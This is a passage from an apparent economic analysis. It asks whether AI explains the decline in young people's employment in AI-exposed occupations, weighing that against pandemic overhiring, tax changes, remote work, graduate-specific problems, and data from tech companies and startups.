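Employers hired heavily for AI-exposed jobs during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. By late 2022, the fall had reversed the 13-point rise. The other 17 points came afterwards and took young people's relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

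The decline continued after late 2022, so it wasn't simply a return to normal. But it had begun before ChatGPT appeared, so at least some of its causes are older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work by Frank and others showing that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate earlier. Those earlier causes may have continued to operate alongside AI.

Another possible cause is a change in American tax law. Starting in 2022, companies could no longer immediately deduct the full cost of software development, which made programmers more expensive to employ. But the Stanford results are similar when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded. This is evidence against both the tax explanation and the idea that the whole decline is a correction for overhiring at technology companies.

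**Remote and offshore work.** Juniors learn partly by watching colleagues, which is harder when everyone works from home. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports on research suggesting that remote work weakens companies' incentives to hire young people. A job that people can do from home is also easier to move abroad.

The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because the same jobs are often suited to both. Journal du Net notes that in the French data, jobs with more remote work are also easier to automate. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and junior employment was much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a lower share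 of juniors among new hires. They suspect that the different data sources explain the different results. The payroll analysis also defines juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seniority levels.

Young people's employment has also grown more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that usually require people to be on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists, than in less exposed ones. Remote and offshore work therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern, although they could account for part of it in jobs such as programming.

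Accounting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap. This may be because something else has hurt the market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI.

The data can't fully separate the effect of AI from a problem specific to graduates, because hardly any graduate occupations have low AI exposure. In the least exposed group, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. In occupations where few workers have degrees, it has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed. The second result is stronger evidence of an AI effect, since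 a problem specific to graduates wouldn't produce it.

Employers in general have been hiring and dismissing fewer people. This hurts anyone who needs a first job. It may hurt young people entering exposed occupations most, because many of them start work only after university. But the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, who start earlier.

None of these factors explains the full decline as well as AI does, but together they could explain a good part of it. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the US states where people use Claude most and fell least where they use it least, which also suggests that AI plays a role. But the states with the heaviest use probably also have more technology companies and remote workers, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the explanations either.

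### Technology companies and startups since 2025

The steepest reported declines are at large technology companies. In Pave's data, the share of workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% to 6.8% between January 2023 and August 2025. Most of that drop could come from workers turning 26 rather than from dismissals.

If the young workers' ages were spread evenly from 21 to 25, about half would have turned 26 by the end of the 31-month period. Even with no dismissals, a complete freeze on hiring people under 26 would therefore have cut their share of an otherwise stable workforce from 15% to about 7%, which is close to the actual figure.

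The Next Web reports that recent graduates still make up 7% of new hires at major technology companies, so hiring didn't stop completely. Some young workers must also have left, or the group must have included more 24- and 25-year-olds than younger people. The starting date also makes the fall look steeper, because by January 2023 technology companies had just finished a hiring boom that probably brought in unusually many graduates.

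The newer data on startups cover team size better than seniority. In Carta's records, startups are hiring 23% less while raising 70% more capital, which suggests that small teams have become more common since Kim and Koning's staff records ended in January 2025. But total hiring can fall without changing the entry-level share. For example, if a startup hires two juniors and three experienced people instead of four and six, its hiring halves but juniors still make up 40% of its hires.

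Brynjolfsson and colleagues say some of the missing junior jobs may have moved to new, smaller businesses. ADP's payroll records run to June 2026 but include few firms with fewer than ten employees, and the main Stanford analysis covers only firms that existed throughout the period. The Stanford results are similar when firms can enter and leave the data, although ADP's customers may not represent new businesses well. If new companies in general are staffed like Kim and Koning's AI-native startups, they are unlikely to replace all the junior jobs that larger employers no longer fill.
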